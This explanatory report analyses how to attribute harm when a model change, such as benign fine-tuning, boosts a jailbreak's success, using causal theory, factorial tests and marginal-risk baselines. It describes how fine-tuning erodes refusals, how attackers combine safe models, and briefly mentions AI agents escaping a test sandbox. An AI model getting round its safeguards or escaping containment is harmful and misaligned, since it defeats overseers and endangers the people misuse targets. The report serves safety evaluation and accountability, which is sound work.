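# Attributing harm when a change to an AI model enables misuse only together with another attack route

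## The parties, the model change and the harm that needs two causes

Harm attribution for an AI model means deciding how much a particular change to the model contributed to someone's misuse of it, and who should answer for the result. This is hardest when the change does no visible damage by itself. For example, a firm might retrain a model on its own records, test it with some dangerous requests, and find that it refuses them as reliably as before. An attacker then uses a trick of wording that occasionally worked on the original model but often works on the retrained one. Most of the resulting harm required both the firm's retraining and the attacker's trick.

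*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" and suggests that the difficulty of proving a direct causal link may be one reason. If so, the small number of documented cases is partly a result of the attribution problem and is not evidence that such harm is rare.

### Models, safeguards and changes

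An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. It contains a network of simple nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one node affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, usually to fit the model to a particular job.

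Customers rarely use a model on its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through an interface.

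A safeguard is a measure that stops or detects misuse. Developers can train safeguards into a model's weights, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for malicious software. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs or monitoring of user activity. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past these measures.

A model change is any alteration to a model or its safeguards since a stated earlier version. Examples include fine-tuning, compression (shrinking a model so that it costs less to run), new tools, a looser filter and a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions that a product sends with each user's request). The earlier version must be stated because judging what a change did means comparing the result with the situation without the change. A second attack route is a separate means of misuse that the model change did not create. It may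 be a jailbreak, a software flaw, a stolen password or another model.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the data contain nothing harmful, and that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this. In the experiments of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), the damage came mostly from instruction-style data (varied requests with helpful answers). Seven chat models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a common dataset of this kind, using LoRA, a training method that needs relatively little computing power. Refusal weakened in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for a single task mostly changed compliance by only a few points,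 but GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model.

When the researchers trained the same model on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a training run, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A description of the training data is therefore weak evidence of what a given change did. Attributing harm to a fine-tune requires measurements of the exact version the attacker used.

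### The parties

The original developer trains the first version, tests it and decides whether and how to release it. The modifier carries out the model change and is often an outsider. Williams and colleagues call such outsiders downstream developers, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that another actor developed, whether by altering its weights or by building software around it. They range from individuals and academic researchers to multinational corporations, and some of them mean harm. An original developer that ships an update or relaxes a filter is also a modifier, and its change raises the same questions.

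The deployer makes the finished system available to users and controls which data and tools it can reach. The attacker misuses the system. Sometimes the owner of third-party software is also involved, because their mistake left a flaw that opens the second attack route. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents being tested at OpenAI with certain safeguards disabled broke out of their isolated environment through an unknown flaw in a third-party program. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

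None of these parties has complete information. A modifier may know little about how the original developer built the model's safeguards, and it never holds the weights if it fine-tunes through the developer's interface. The original developer cannot foresee every modification others will make. Williams and colleagues call the outcome "distributed responsibility".

In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his website, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source software project Drupal, proposes assigning responsibility according to what each party controls. Model developers should answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Several of them may share responsibility for one incident, because each controlled a different opportunity to prevent it. This is a sensible way to identify who might be responsible, but it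 does not show that any one party's choice made a difference to the harm. For example, a modifier had full control over its fine-tuning run even if the attack would have worked just as well on the original model.

### Cause, contribution and answerability

Arguments about such cases tend to confuse three questions: whether the change was a cause of the harm, how much it contributed, and who should answer for it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern distinguishes them with an example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). A doctor treats a patient with a drug, and the patient dies of it. The treatment was a cause of the death, and the doctor's contribution may be as large as it can be, since the patient would have lived without the treatment. But if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, perhaps he should not be blamed. Halpern adds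 that a court may care less about what the doctor knew than about what he should have known. A modifier who unknowingly weakens a model's refusals is in much the same position, so the question becomes which tests a competent modifier would have run.

Halpern gives numerical answers to the second and third questions, using measures from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*. A factor either is a cause or isn't, but responsibility comes in degrees. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing this factor alone would change the outcome. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, all eleven voters are still causes, but five other votes would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's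 degree is 1/6.

Blame is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected, given what the agent knew. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. So a party can carry some blame without having caused anything. The reverse is also possible, as when a doctor causes a death without being to blame.

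### How two factors can combine

Halpern's stock example is a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. Write L = 1 if lightning strikes, MD = 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and FF = 1 if the forest burns. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, then FF = min(L, MD). If the wood is dry enough that either would start one, then FF = max(L, MD). In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the wet forest is an ordinary case of concurrent causes, which are individually necessary but only jointly sufficient. The dry forest is a case of overdetermination, where each cause is sufficient alone.

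The degrees of responsibility differ between the two forests. In the wet forest, removing either the match or the lightning prevents the fire, so each has degree 1. In the dry forest, removing one prevents the fire only if the other has already been removed, so each has degree 1/2. These degrees measure how close each factor came to being decisive. They add up to 2 in the wet forest, so they can't be used directly to divide the cost of the damage.

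In another pattern, the second attack route occasionally works on its own, and the model change makes it work more often. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) presents evidence of this in real models, where fine-tuning on entirely benign data substantially raised susceptibility to jailbreaks when the data closely resembled the model's earlier safety training data.

Equations like the two above can't express "more often" as written, but Halpern has a way to add it. Lightning, for example, does not always start a fire. One could give it a probability of, say, 0.8, but he prefers to add the hidden conditions that determine whether a fire starts, such as how dry the wood is or how much undergrowth there is. For an attack on a model, the hidden conditions would include the exact wording of the request and the randomness in how the model picks its words. On this view, strengthening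 covers a mixture of successful attempts, some in which the attack route would have been enough by itself and others in which the attacker also needed the model change.

The attribution problem in this report arises when the harm requires both the model change and the other attack route, or when one strengthens the effect of the other. A competent test of the changed model can miss either pattern. Any such test would reveal a change that is enough to cause the harm by itself, although that case raises legal puzzles of its own.

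### A running example

Suppose a small software firm, the modifier, fine-tunes an open-weight model on old invoices so that it assigns each new invoice to the right account. An online bookkeeping service, the deployer, offers the fine-tuned model to its customers as an assistant. An attacker opens an ordinary customer account and tries to make the assistant write a working program for stealing passwords. The attacker has a jailbreak, a passage of text that was circulating online before the firm fine-tuned the model. The baseline is the original model in the same service, behind the same filters.

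The attack success rate is the share of misuse attempts that achieve the harmful result, in this case a working program. The four possible situations have these rates:

| | Original version | Version with the model change |
|---|---|---|
| Without the jailbreak | 1% | 1% |
| With the jailbreak | 5% | 41% |

The figures are invented to illustrate a pattern and are round to keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates for any real model.

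The firm tests its fine-tuned model with plain harmful requests and finds that 1% succeed. It looks up the figure for the original version, which is also 1%, and concludes that its change is harmless. The original developer has tried the jailbreak on its own release, found that 5% of attempts succeed, and accepted that rate. Both measurements are correct, but neither party tested the jailbreak on the fine-tuned model, where it succeeds 41% of the time. The example is deliberately unfavorable to the firm, because many real fine-tunes would have given some warning. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, most of the damage from instruction-style data showed up as plain compliance with harmful requests. Invoice sorting is closer to the single-task data that mostly left refusals intact.

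### What the answer is for

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré calls the notion of cause a "multi-purpose tool" in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. People use it to predict what will happen, explain what did happen, and decide who is responsible. Someone who asks how far the invoice fine-tune caused a theft of passwords may have any of these purposes, and the right answer depends on which.

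Before release, the firm wants to know how much extra harm to expect from this version. That depends on the gap between 5% and 41% and on how many attackers will use a jailbreak. When choosing a repair, it is more useful to compare remedies. Withdrawing the fine-tuned version would lower the rate from 41% to 5%, and blocking the jailbreak would lower it to 1%. On those numbers, blocking the jailbreak is better, though the firm may be able to act only on its own model, and attackers may find another wording. The choice of remedy does not establish whether anyone acted wrongly.

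An incident report covers past events, but it too can avoid assigning fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (2022), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, determines one or more "probable causes" so that it can recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. Under its rules, it does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. An investigator taking the same approach could list the fine-tune, the jailbreak and the missing combined test as causes without ranking them.

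A liability claim is narrower and harder to prove because it concerns one victim and one theft. The four rates describe many attempts and don't show whether this theft would have failed on the original version. Honoré explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer can be liable for what an employee did, and a person whose lawful, careful conduct leads to harm may owe nothing. The firm could therefore be found to have caused the harm and still not be liable.

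## Testing the change and the attack route separately and together

In the bookkeeping example, the firm and the original developer together measured three of the four situations but missed the one with the 41% success rate. The remedy is to measure all four on the same tasks, which statisticians call a two-by-two factorial experiment and use when one factor might change the effect of another. This requires access to both versions of the model and a reason to try the attack on each. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model has access to both, but one that fine-tunes through a developer's interface has it only while the developer keeps the earlier version running.

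### Setting up the four cells

The tester first writes down exactly what changed. "The invoice fine-tune" is too vague because the fine-tuned model may also run with a new system prompt or in a compressed form, and either could affect the result. The tester needs to record the weights of both versions, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Everything except the change under test should stay the same.

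The attack route needs a clear "off" state. For a jailbreak, that is the same request without the jailbreak text. For a software flaw, it is the patched program, and for a stolen password, it is an ordinary customer's access.

Testers need to define the harmful outcome just as carefully. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce earlier researchers' published jailbreak success rates, partly because "success" had no standard meaning. Some studies counted any reply that wasn't an explicit refusal, some required a substantive attempt, and others required a reply that served the harmful purpose. In the bookkeeping example, the tester has to take each program the assistant writes, run it on an isolated computer, and check whether it steals a password.

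Testing against a baseline other than the original model answers a different question, and the choice of baseline can change the result a great deal. Someone also has to keep a copy of whichever version serves as the baseline. Maple and colleagues selected ten models but could finish testing only eight, because the hosting company changed its offering soon afterward. An investigator who wants to replay an attack after an accident faces the same difficulty.

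The tester then runs every task the same number of times in all four cells, in shuffled order. With 200 attempts per cell, the rates in the example correspond to 2 successes for each version without the jailbreak, and 10 for the original version and 82 for the fine-tuned version with it.

### The interaction contrast

Write N for the success rate with neither factor, C for the rate with only the change, R for the rate with only the attack route, and B for the rate with both. The interaction contrast is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

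(B − N) − (C − N) − (R − N) = B − C − R + N

In the example, this is 41 − 1 − 5 + 1 = 36 percentage points. The fine-tune and the jailbreak together raise the success rate by 40 points. The jailbreak alone raises it by 4 points and the fine-tune alone doesn't raise it, so the other 36 points appear only when both are present.

Halpern's two forests are the extreme cases. In the wet forest, which burns only with both lightning and a match, the four rates are 0, 0, 0 and 100%, and the contrast is +100. In the dry forest, where either is enough, the rates are 0, 100, 100 and 100%, and the contrast is −100. A positive contrast therefore suggests that the factors need or strengthen each other. A negative one suggests that they duplicate each other, but two attack routes that work independently also give a negative contrast, because some attempts would have succeeded by either route. If one works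 40% of the time and the other 50%, at least one works 70% of the time, and the contrast is −20.

The contrast can differ from the effect of the change on jailbreak attacks, which is B − R. Both are 36 points in the example only because the fine-tune has no effect on its own. If it had also raised the success rate of plain requests from 1% to 11%, the contrast would fall to 26 points, while the change would still add 36 points to the success rate of jailbreak attacks. A report on the firm's contribution should give both figures, along with the four rates. The amount of harm also depends on how often attackers use the jailbreak, and determining whether the change caused a particular theft requires the causal tests.

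These are estimates from a limited number of attempts. For independent attempts, each cell contributes p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the contrast, where p is the success rate and n the number of attempts. The standard error is the square root of the sum:

√[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.59) / 200] ≈ 0.039

The standard error is about 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 28 to 44. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the cell with both factors, so extra attempts there reduce the error most. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

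The low rates are less certain than they look. Two successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the true rate could have tripled even though the firm measured 1% both before and after the change.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty tasks repeated ten times each provide less information than 200 different tasks, because some tasks are easy for the attacker every time. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the variance within each cell grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the interval widens to roughly 21 to 51. Using the same tasks in all four cells can recover some of the lost precision, since an easy task tends to raise several rates at once and part of that effect cancels in the contrast. A tester can account for both the repeated attempts and the shared tasks by randomly resampling whole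 tasks many times and recalculating the contrast each time.

Even then, the interval covers only this one fine-tuned version and not what another random seed might have produced.

### Adding or multiplying

Whether two factors interact depends partly on what counts as "no interaction". The contrast above assumes that separate effects add. Someone could instead assume that they multiply, so that a change that doubles the success rate and a jailbreak that triples it should together raise it sixfold. The matching measure is the ratio (B × N) / (C × R), which equals 1 when the effects multiply exactly. The two measures can disagree, as these invented rates show:

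| Neither | Change only | Route only | Both | Contrast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 41% | +36 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 20% | +12 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% | +5 | 0.75 |

The top row is the bookkeeping example. The middle row shows a clear interaction on an additive scale but none on a multiplicative scale. In the bottom row, the factors strengthen each other on one of these scales and weaken each other on the other, even though the data are the same.

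For attributing harm, the additive scale is usually the better choice because it measures extra successful attacks per hundred attempts, and successful attacks are what harm victims. The ratio can be more useful for applying a result to a setting where attacks generally succeed more or less often. Since the choice of measure can make an interaction appear or disappear, a report should state which one it uses and give all four rates. This problem doesn't arise in the bookkeeping case, where the change has no effect by itself, because both measures then depend only on how B compares with R and always agree on the direction.

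### Experiments with joint effects

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, with another model as the second attack route. They call a model safe for a task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, which is how developers have traditionally tested their models. Their simulated attacker had one of three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, a strong model that refused nearly all harmful requests, and a weaker open-weight model that usually complied but often lacked the skill. In one experiment, the attacker had to produce 300 programs that each did a stated job and contained a deliberate security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the results.

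Llama 2 70B, one of the weaker models, succeeded in 2.0% of attempts with a single prompt, and Claude 3 Opus never succeeded. With both models available, the attacker succeeded in 42.7% of attempts. To test whether the gain came from working in several steps rather than from combining models, the researchers had each model work through several steps alone. Llama succeeded in 3.3% of attempts, and Claude still never succeeded. If an attacker with neither model always fails, as the researchers assumed, the interaction contrast is 42.7 − 3.3 − 0 + 0 = 39.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.

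Not every pair behaved like this. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24.3% of attempts alone and 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus, so the stronger model improved an attack that worked without it. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25.3% alone and 24.3% with Claude 3 Haiku, so a tester can't assume a joint effect just because an attacker could combine two models. In another experiment, on 130 hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded in 21.5% of cases, while its members succeeded in 10.8% and 1.5% separately. The experiments show that two models can pass separate tests and fail a joint one, but the success rates don't indicate how current systems would perform, because the tasks were synthetic and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

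With three factors, the full design tests eight combinations. A smaller design starts with all three present and removes one at a time. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on attacks that relied on three modified "skills", which are add-on packages for an AI agent. Removing one of the three modifications cut attack success to 13–18%. The study used cases chosen to need all three modifications, so the result illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how common such cases are. Removing factors one at a time also fails in the dry forest example, where removing either the match or the lightning changes nothing because the other still starts the fire. Their effect appears only when both are removed.

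The benchmark by Maple and colleagues, published in October 2026 by the AI engineering consortium MLCommons, varies the attack route but not the change to the model. The researchers gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark's main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the drop in the share of safe responses under attack, which averaged 7.57 percentage points.

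Each such gap describes only one version of a model, so measuring the effect of a change requires comparing the gaps from before and after it. In the bookkeeping example, the original version's safe responses fall from 99% to 95% under the jailbreak, a gap of 4 points, and the fine-tuned version's fall from 99% to 59%, a gap of 40 points. The interaction contrast is the difference between the gaps, 36 points. A modifier could therefore fill all four cells by running an existing benchmark of this kind on both versions.

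The results by category also bear on the firm's mistake, because a low rate of unsafe responses to plain requests did not indicate resistance to attack. Plain requests about violent crime had the lowest unsafe rate, 1.56%, but that rate rose the most under attack, by 15.11 percentage points. Indiscriminate weapons had the next largest increase, from 3.65% to 17.85%. Sexual content had the highest plain rate, 20.31%, which fell slightly under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak has more refusals to bypass where the model refuses more often. They caution that the requests were not a random sample of each category, and that a high starting rate leaves less room for an increase.

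### Which baseline to use

The 36-point figure measures the effect of the firm's change on the model it started from. If the bookkeeping service would otherwise have released no assistant, and the attacker had no other tool, the comparison is between 41% and zero, so all 41 points count. If a free model from another developer would have given the attacker a working program in 35% of attempts, the fine-tuned assistant adds only 6 points.

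All three answers can be correct. The previous version is the natural baseline for judging the modifier because it isolates what the modifier changed. A baseline of no release suits the deployer's and original developer's decisions about whether to offer the system at all. Comparing the model with other available models shows how much harder the attacker's task would have been without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible baselines, including human performance on the task and the state of the world at an earlier date.

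Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. The idea became prominent in the dispute over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing it and found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps: specifying the threat, describing the risk that exists without open models, describing the existing defenses, presenting evidence of the added risk, considering how hard that risk would be to defend against, and stating the uncertainties and assumptions.

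The case for this baseline is that restricting a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, report that under the framework, the marginal risk of open models was low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise reserves "heightened marginal risk" for a model that is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The baseline is also practical because, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out, comparing two models is usually easier than estimating the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe.

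The main objection is that the baseline moves as new models are released. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Under the post-AI baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises an attack's success rate by 4 points over the best model before it. The rate climbs from 1% to 41%, yet all ten releases pass a rule that allows any increase below 5 points.

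David Krueger, an AI researcher, criticizes the idea of marginal risk itself in *marginal risk is bs*. A developer can shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and several developers can each add a small amount in the same month. Krueger also doubts the moral argument, since one laboratory's poor security doesn't excuse another's. A reader's reply to the essay uses an invented scenario to show how far marginal and total risk can diverge. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of having failed to make it safe. The total risk is about 89%, but removing one developer lowers it by less than 3 percentage points, so each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

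Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably assess each other's models and safeguards, and warn that the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for everyone.

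The argument that attackers could simply use another model holds only if they know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, citing an experiment by Jones and colleagues. Claude 3 Opus alone always failed the harmful task in that experiment, so an assessor who compared it with Llama 2 70B would have found no marginal risk. But adding Opus to what the attacker already had raised the success rate from about 3% to 43%. A sound assessment of marginal risk therefore tests the new model together with the attacker's existing tools, as well as comparing it with them.

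For attribution, the main comparison should be with the previous version, with the other baselines reported beside it. The free model in the example would make the firm's mistake matter less in practice, but it wouldn't change what the fine-tune did to the assistant. A baseline fixed at a stated date also shows a gradual rise that comparisons with the latest competitor hide.

### How tests mislead

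Even 20,000 plain requests to each version would have given the firm a very precise estimate of the fine-tune's separate effect, which was zero, but no information about its joint effect with the attack route.

Filling all four cells can also mislead if the attack suits one version better than the other. The jailbreak in the example was circulating before the fine-tune, so whoever wrote it could only have adapted it to earlier models. An attacker who spent a week adapting it to each version might exceed 41% on the fine-tuned version and 5% on the original. If that work raised the original's rate to 30% and left the other at 41%, the contrast would drop from 36 points to 11. The tester should run the fixed jailbreak on both versions to measure how the change affects a known attack, then give an attacker equal time to find the best wording for each version to measure how much the change helps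 a determined attacker.

Maple and colleagues had this problem in their benchmark. They chose each attack's settings by testing them on three models, one of which, Qwen 2.5 7B, they later scored. One attack also used Qwen to generate its prompts. They acknowledge that Qwen's measured gap may be too large as a result.

Another error is to change several things at once. Suppose the invoice firm ships its fine-tune on the same day that the bookkeeping service loosens its output filter. Comparing the old and new assistants measures the combined effect, so neither party can tell what its own change did. Testing every combination of the two changes and one attack route takes eight cells, or 1,600 attempts at 200 per cell, which is practical when a computer can check the results. The same problem arises when comparing versions of the benchmark. An earlier version reported a gap of 19.8 points, compared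 with 7.57 in October 2026. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as evidence that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and graders had all changed.

An unreliable grader is harder to notice. When checked against human labels, the automated grader in the MLCommons benchmark judged 16.4% of unsafe responses safe and 37.9% of safe responses unsafe. If a grader with those error rates scored the bookkeeping test, a true rate of 1% would appear as about 38%, and a true rate of 41% as about 57%. If the errors were the same in every cell, the interaction would still be visible, but it would measure about 16 points instead of 36, because the errors would multiply it by 1 − 0.164 − 0.379 = 0.457.

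Errors that differ between cells are worse because they can create a false interaction. Suppose no attempt succeeds in any cell, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of responses in three cells and 20% in the fourth, where the model writes in an unusual format. The apparent contrast is 18 points. Such uneven error rates are realistic. A grader that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report at least that share as unsafe even if every response were harmless, yet the benchmark's reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. The error rates from the 859 human-labeled responses therefore can't have applied to the whole benchmark. To correct for grading errors, a tester needs a sample of human-checked responses from each of the four cells.

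Those human checkers should not know which cell a response came from. Jones and colleagues labeled the images in one experiment themselves, in shuffled order and without seeing how each had been made. In the bookkeeping test, running the program on an isolated test computer shows whether it steals a password, which removes most of the need for judgment.

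## Deciding whether the change was a cause

The four success rates show that the invoice fine-tune makes jailbreak attacks succeed more often, but not that it caused any particular theft. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses "type causality" for general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", and "actual causality" for claims about what caused a particular event, such as one man's cancer last year.

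In one successful attack, the attacker pastes the jailbreak and a request for a password-stealing program into the bookkeeping assistant, the assistant writes the program, and the attacker uses it to steal a customer's passwords. We assume for now that this attack needed both the fine-tuning and the jailbreak, meaning that the original version would have refused the same text and the fine-tuned version would have refused the request without the jailbreak. Let F = 1 if the assistant runs the fine-tuned version, J = 1 if the attacker uses the jailbreak, and T = 1 if the theft happens. Then T = min(F, J), the same equation as in the wet forest example.

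### Three tests of the same attack

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it by far the dominant explicit test in criminal law and in tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs. If F is set to 0 and J stays at 1, the result is min(0, 1) = 0, so there is no theft and the fine-tune is a cause. Setting J to 0 instead gives the same result, so the jailbreak is a cause too.

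An investigator needs to specify what "without it" means. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor drowns. Whether destroying it made a difference depends on whether it would otherwise have been ready for use or heavy seas would have destroyed it anyway. For the bookkeeping assistant, the stated baseline specifies the alternative. An investigator who instead imagined the service buying an equally weak fine-tune from another firm would conclude that this firm's work made no difference.

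A claim based on fault may need a narrower comparison. If the firm's only fault was skipping the joint test, the question is whether running it would have prevented the theft. If the firm would have released the model even after seeing the 41%, skipping the test made no difference to the theft, even though releasing the model did.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test from earlier work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) explains that, under this test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The investigator lists actual conditions that were together enough for the theft: the fine-tune, the jailbreak, the request, the attacker's account and a working service. The investigator then checks whether the set would still be enough after removing the fine-tune.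 It would not, because the original version would have refused, so the fine-tune is a cause. The fine-tune only has to be necessary to that set, so it counts as a cause even if the theft might have been possible by some other means.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built their definition on equations like T = min(F, J). They published it in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, a factor (or a combination of factors) is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

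1. The factor and the harm both actually occurred.
2. Giving the factor some other value would have prevented the harm, while a chosen group of other variables, possibly none, stays frozen at the values they actually had.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

In the bookkeeping case, F and T are both 1. Changing F to 0 while freezing nothing makes T 0. The fine-tune is a single factor, so it has no unnecessary parts to remove. Halpern proves that every but-for cause qualifies under all three versions of the definition, because an investigator can always choose to freeze nothing. So when a harm needed both factors, the modifier can't avoid being counted as a cause by arguing for a different version.

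### When another model would have served as well

Now suppose the attacker also had a free, unmodified model from another developer that would have written an equally good program. The attacker never opened this model, but would have used it if the assistant had refused.

Under the but-for test, the fine-tune is no longer a cause, because the theft would have happened without it. The free model isn't a cause either, because the assistant had already written the program. This result is hard to accept, because one of the two models wrote the program that carried out the theft.

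One way to keep the but-for test is to describe the harm more precisely. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, takes this approach. Without the fine-tune, a different program would have stolen the passwords, perhaps an hour later, so *this* theft would not have occurred. But a precise enough description also makes trivial influences count as causes. Fumerton and Kress point out that a pedestrian near a shooting exerts a slight gravitational pull on the bullet, so the victim would have died in a very slightly different way without the pedestrian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more limited rule, under which a cause must make the harm happen earlier. The fine-tune would qualify if it made the theft happen an hour earlier.

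The NESS test needs no such adjustment. Under this test, the fine-tune was a cause because the fine-tune, the jailbreak and the request were together sufficient for the theft, and the jailbreak and the request would not have been sufficient without the fine-tune. This set of sufficient conditions does not have to include the unused model.

For the Halpern–Pearl definition, the investigator has to describe how the theft came about. Halpern explains why with a story about Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Equations that contain only the two throws can't distinguish Suzy from Billy, so Halpern adds variables for whose rock actually hit. In the bookkeeping case, let M = 1 if the attacker has the free model, A = 1 if the assistant writes the program, and G = 1 if the free model writes it:

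- A = min(F, J)
- G = 1 if M = 1 and A = 0, and otherwise G = 0
- T = max(A, G)

In the actual case, A was 1 and G was 0. If we freeze G at 0 and change F to 0, the assistant writes nothing, the free model still writes nothing, and there is no theft, so the fine-tune is a cause. If we change M to 0 instead, A stays at 1 and the theft goes ahead whichever other variables we freeze, so the unused model is not a cause.

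That result depends on the choice of variables. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. If each track has its own variable, flipping the switch is a cause, unless the investigator also rules out abnormal alternatives. Similarly, an investigator who recorded only which model the attacker used would find that the fine-tune did not cause the theft. Separate variables seem better here, because whether each model wrote a program is a separate fact that someone could check. Still, the firm could reasonably say that the attacker would have committed the same theft with another model.

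In the dry-forest variation, the attacker asks both models and runs both programs at the same moment, and either program alone would have stolen the passwords. Neither model is a but-for cause. Both pass the NESS test, each as part of its own sufficient set, and both are causes under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Under the 2015 version, the free model can be held fixed only in its actual, working state, so changing the fine-tune (F) alone would not prevent the theft. The fine-tune and the free model together form a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that such parts are often what people ordinarily call causes.

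| Is the fine-tune a cause? | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft needed the fine-tune and the jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The free model was an unused backup | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both models supplied a working program at once | No | Yes | Part of a cause |

The but-for test fails most seriously when several parties each weaken a safeguard. Suppose a theft needs only two of the fine-tune, a loosened filter and the jailbreak, and all three are present. Removing any one would not prevent the theft, so the firm and the bookkeeping service can each truthfully say it would have happened anyway. All three factors pass the NESS test. An investigator should start with the but-for test because it is simple, but should not use a "no" to clear a party before checking for a backup or duplicate cause.

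### Objections to the NESS test

The NESS test handles these variations well, but there is no agreed meaning of "sufficient", its key word. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates the problem with an example from Wright. Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to be sufficient together for death, while drinking the tea without the poison is not. The poisoning therefore passes the test, even though the bullet killed Victoria.

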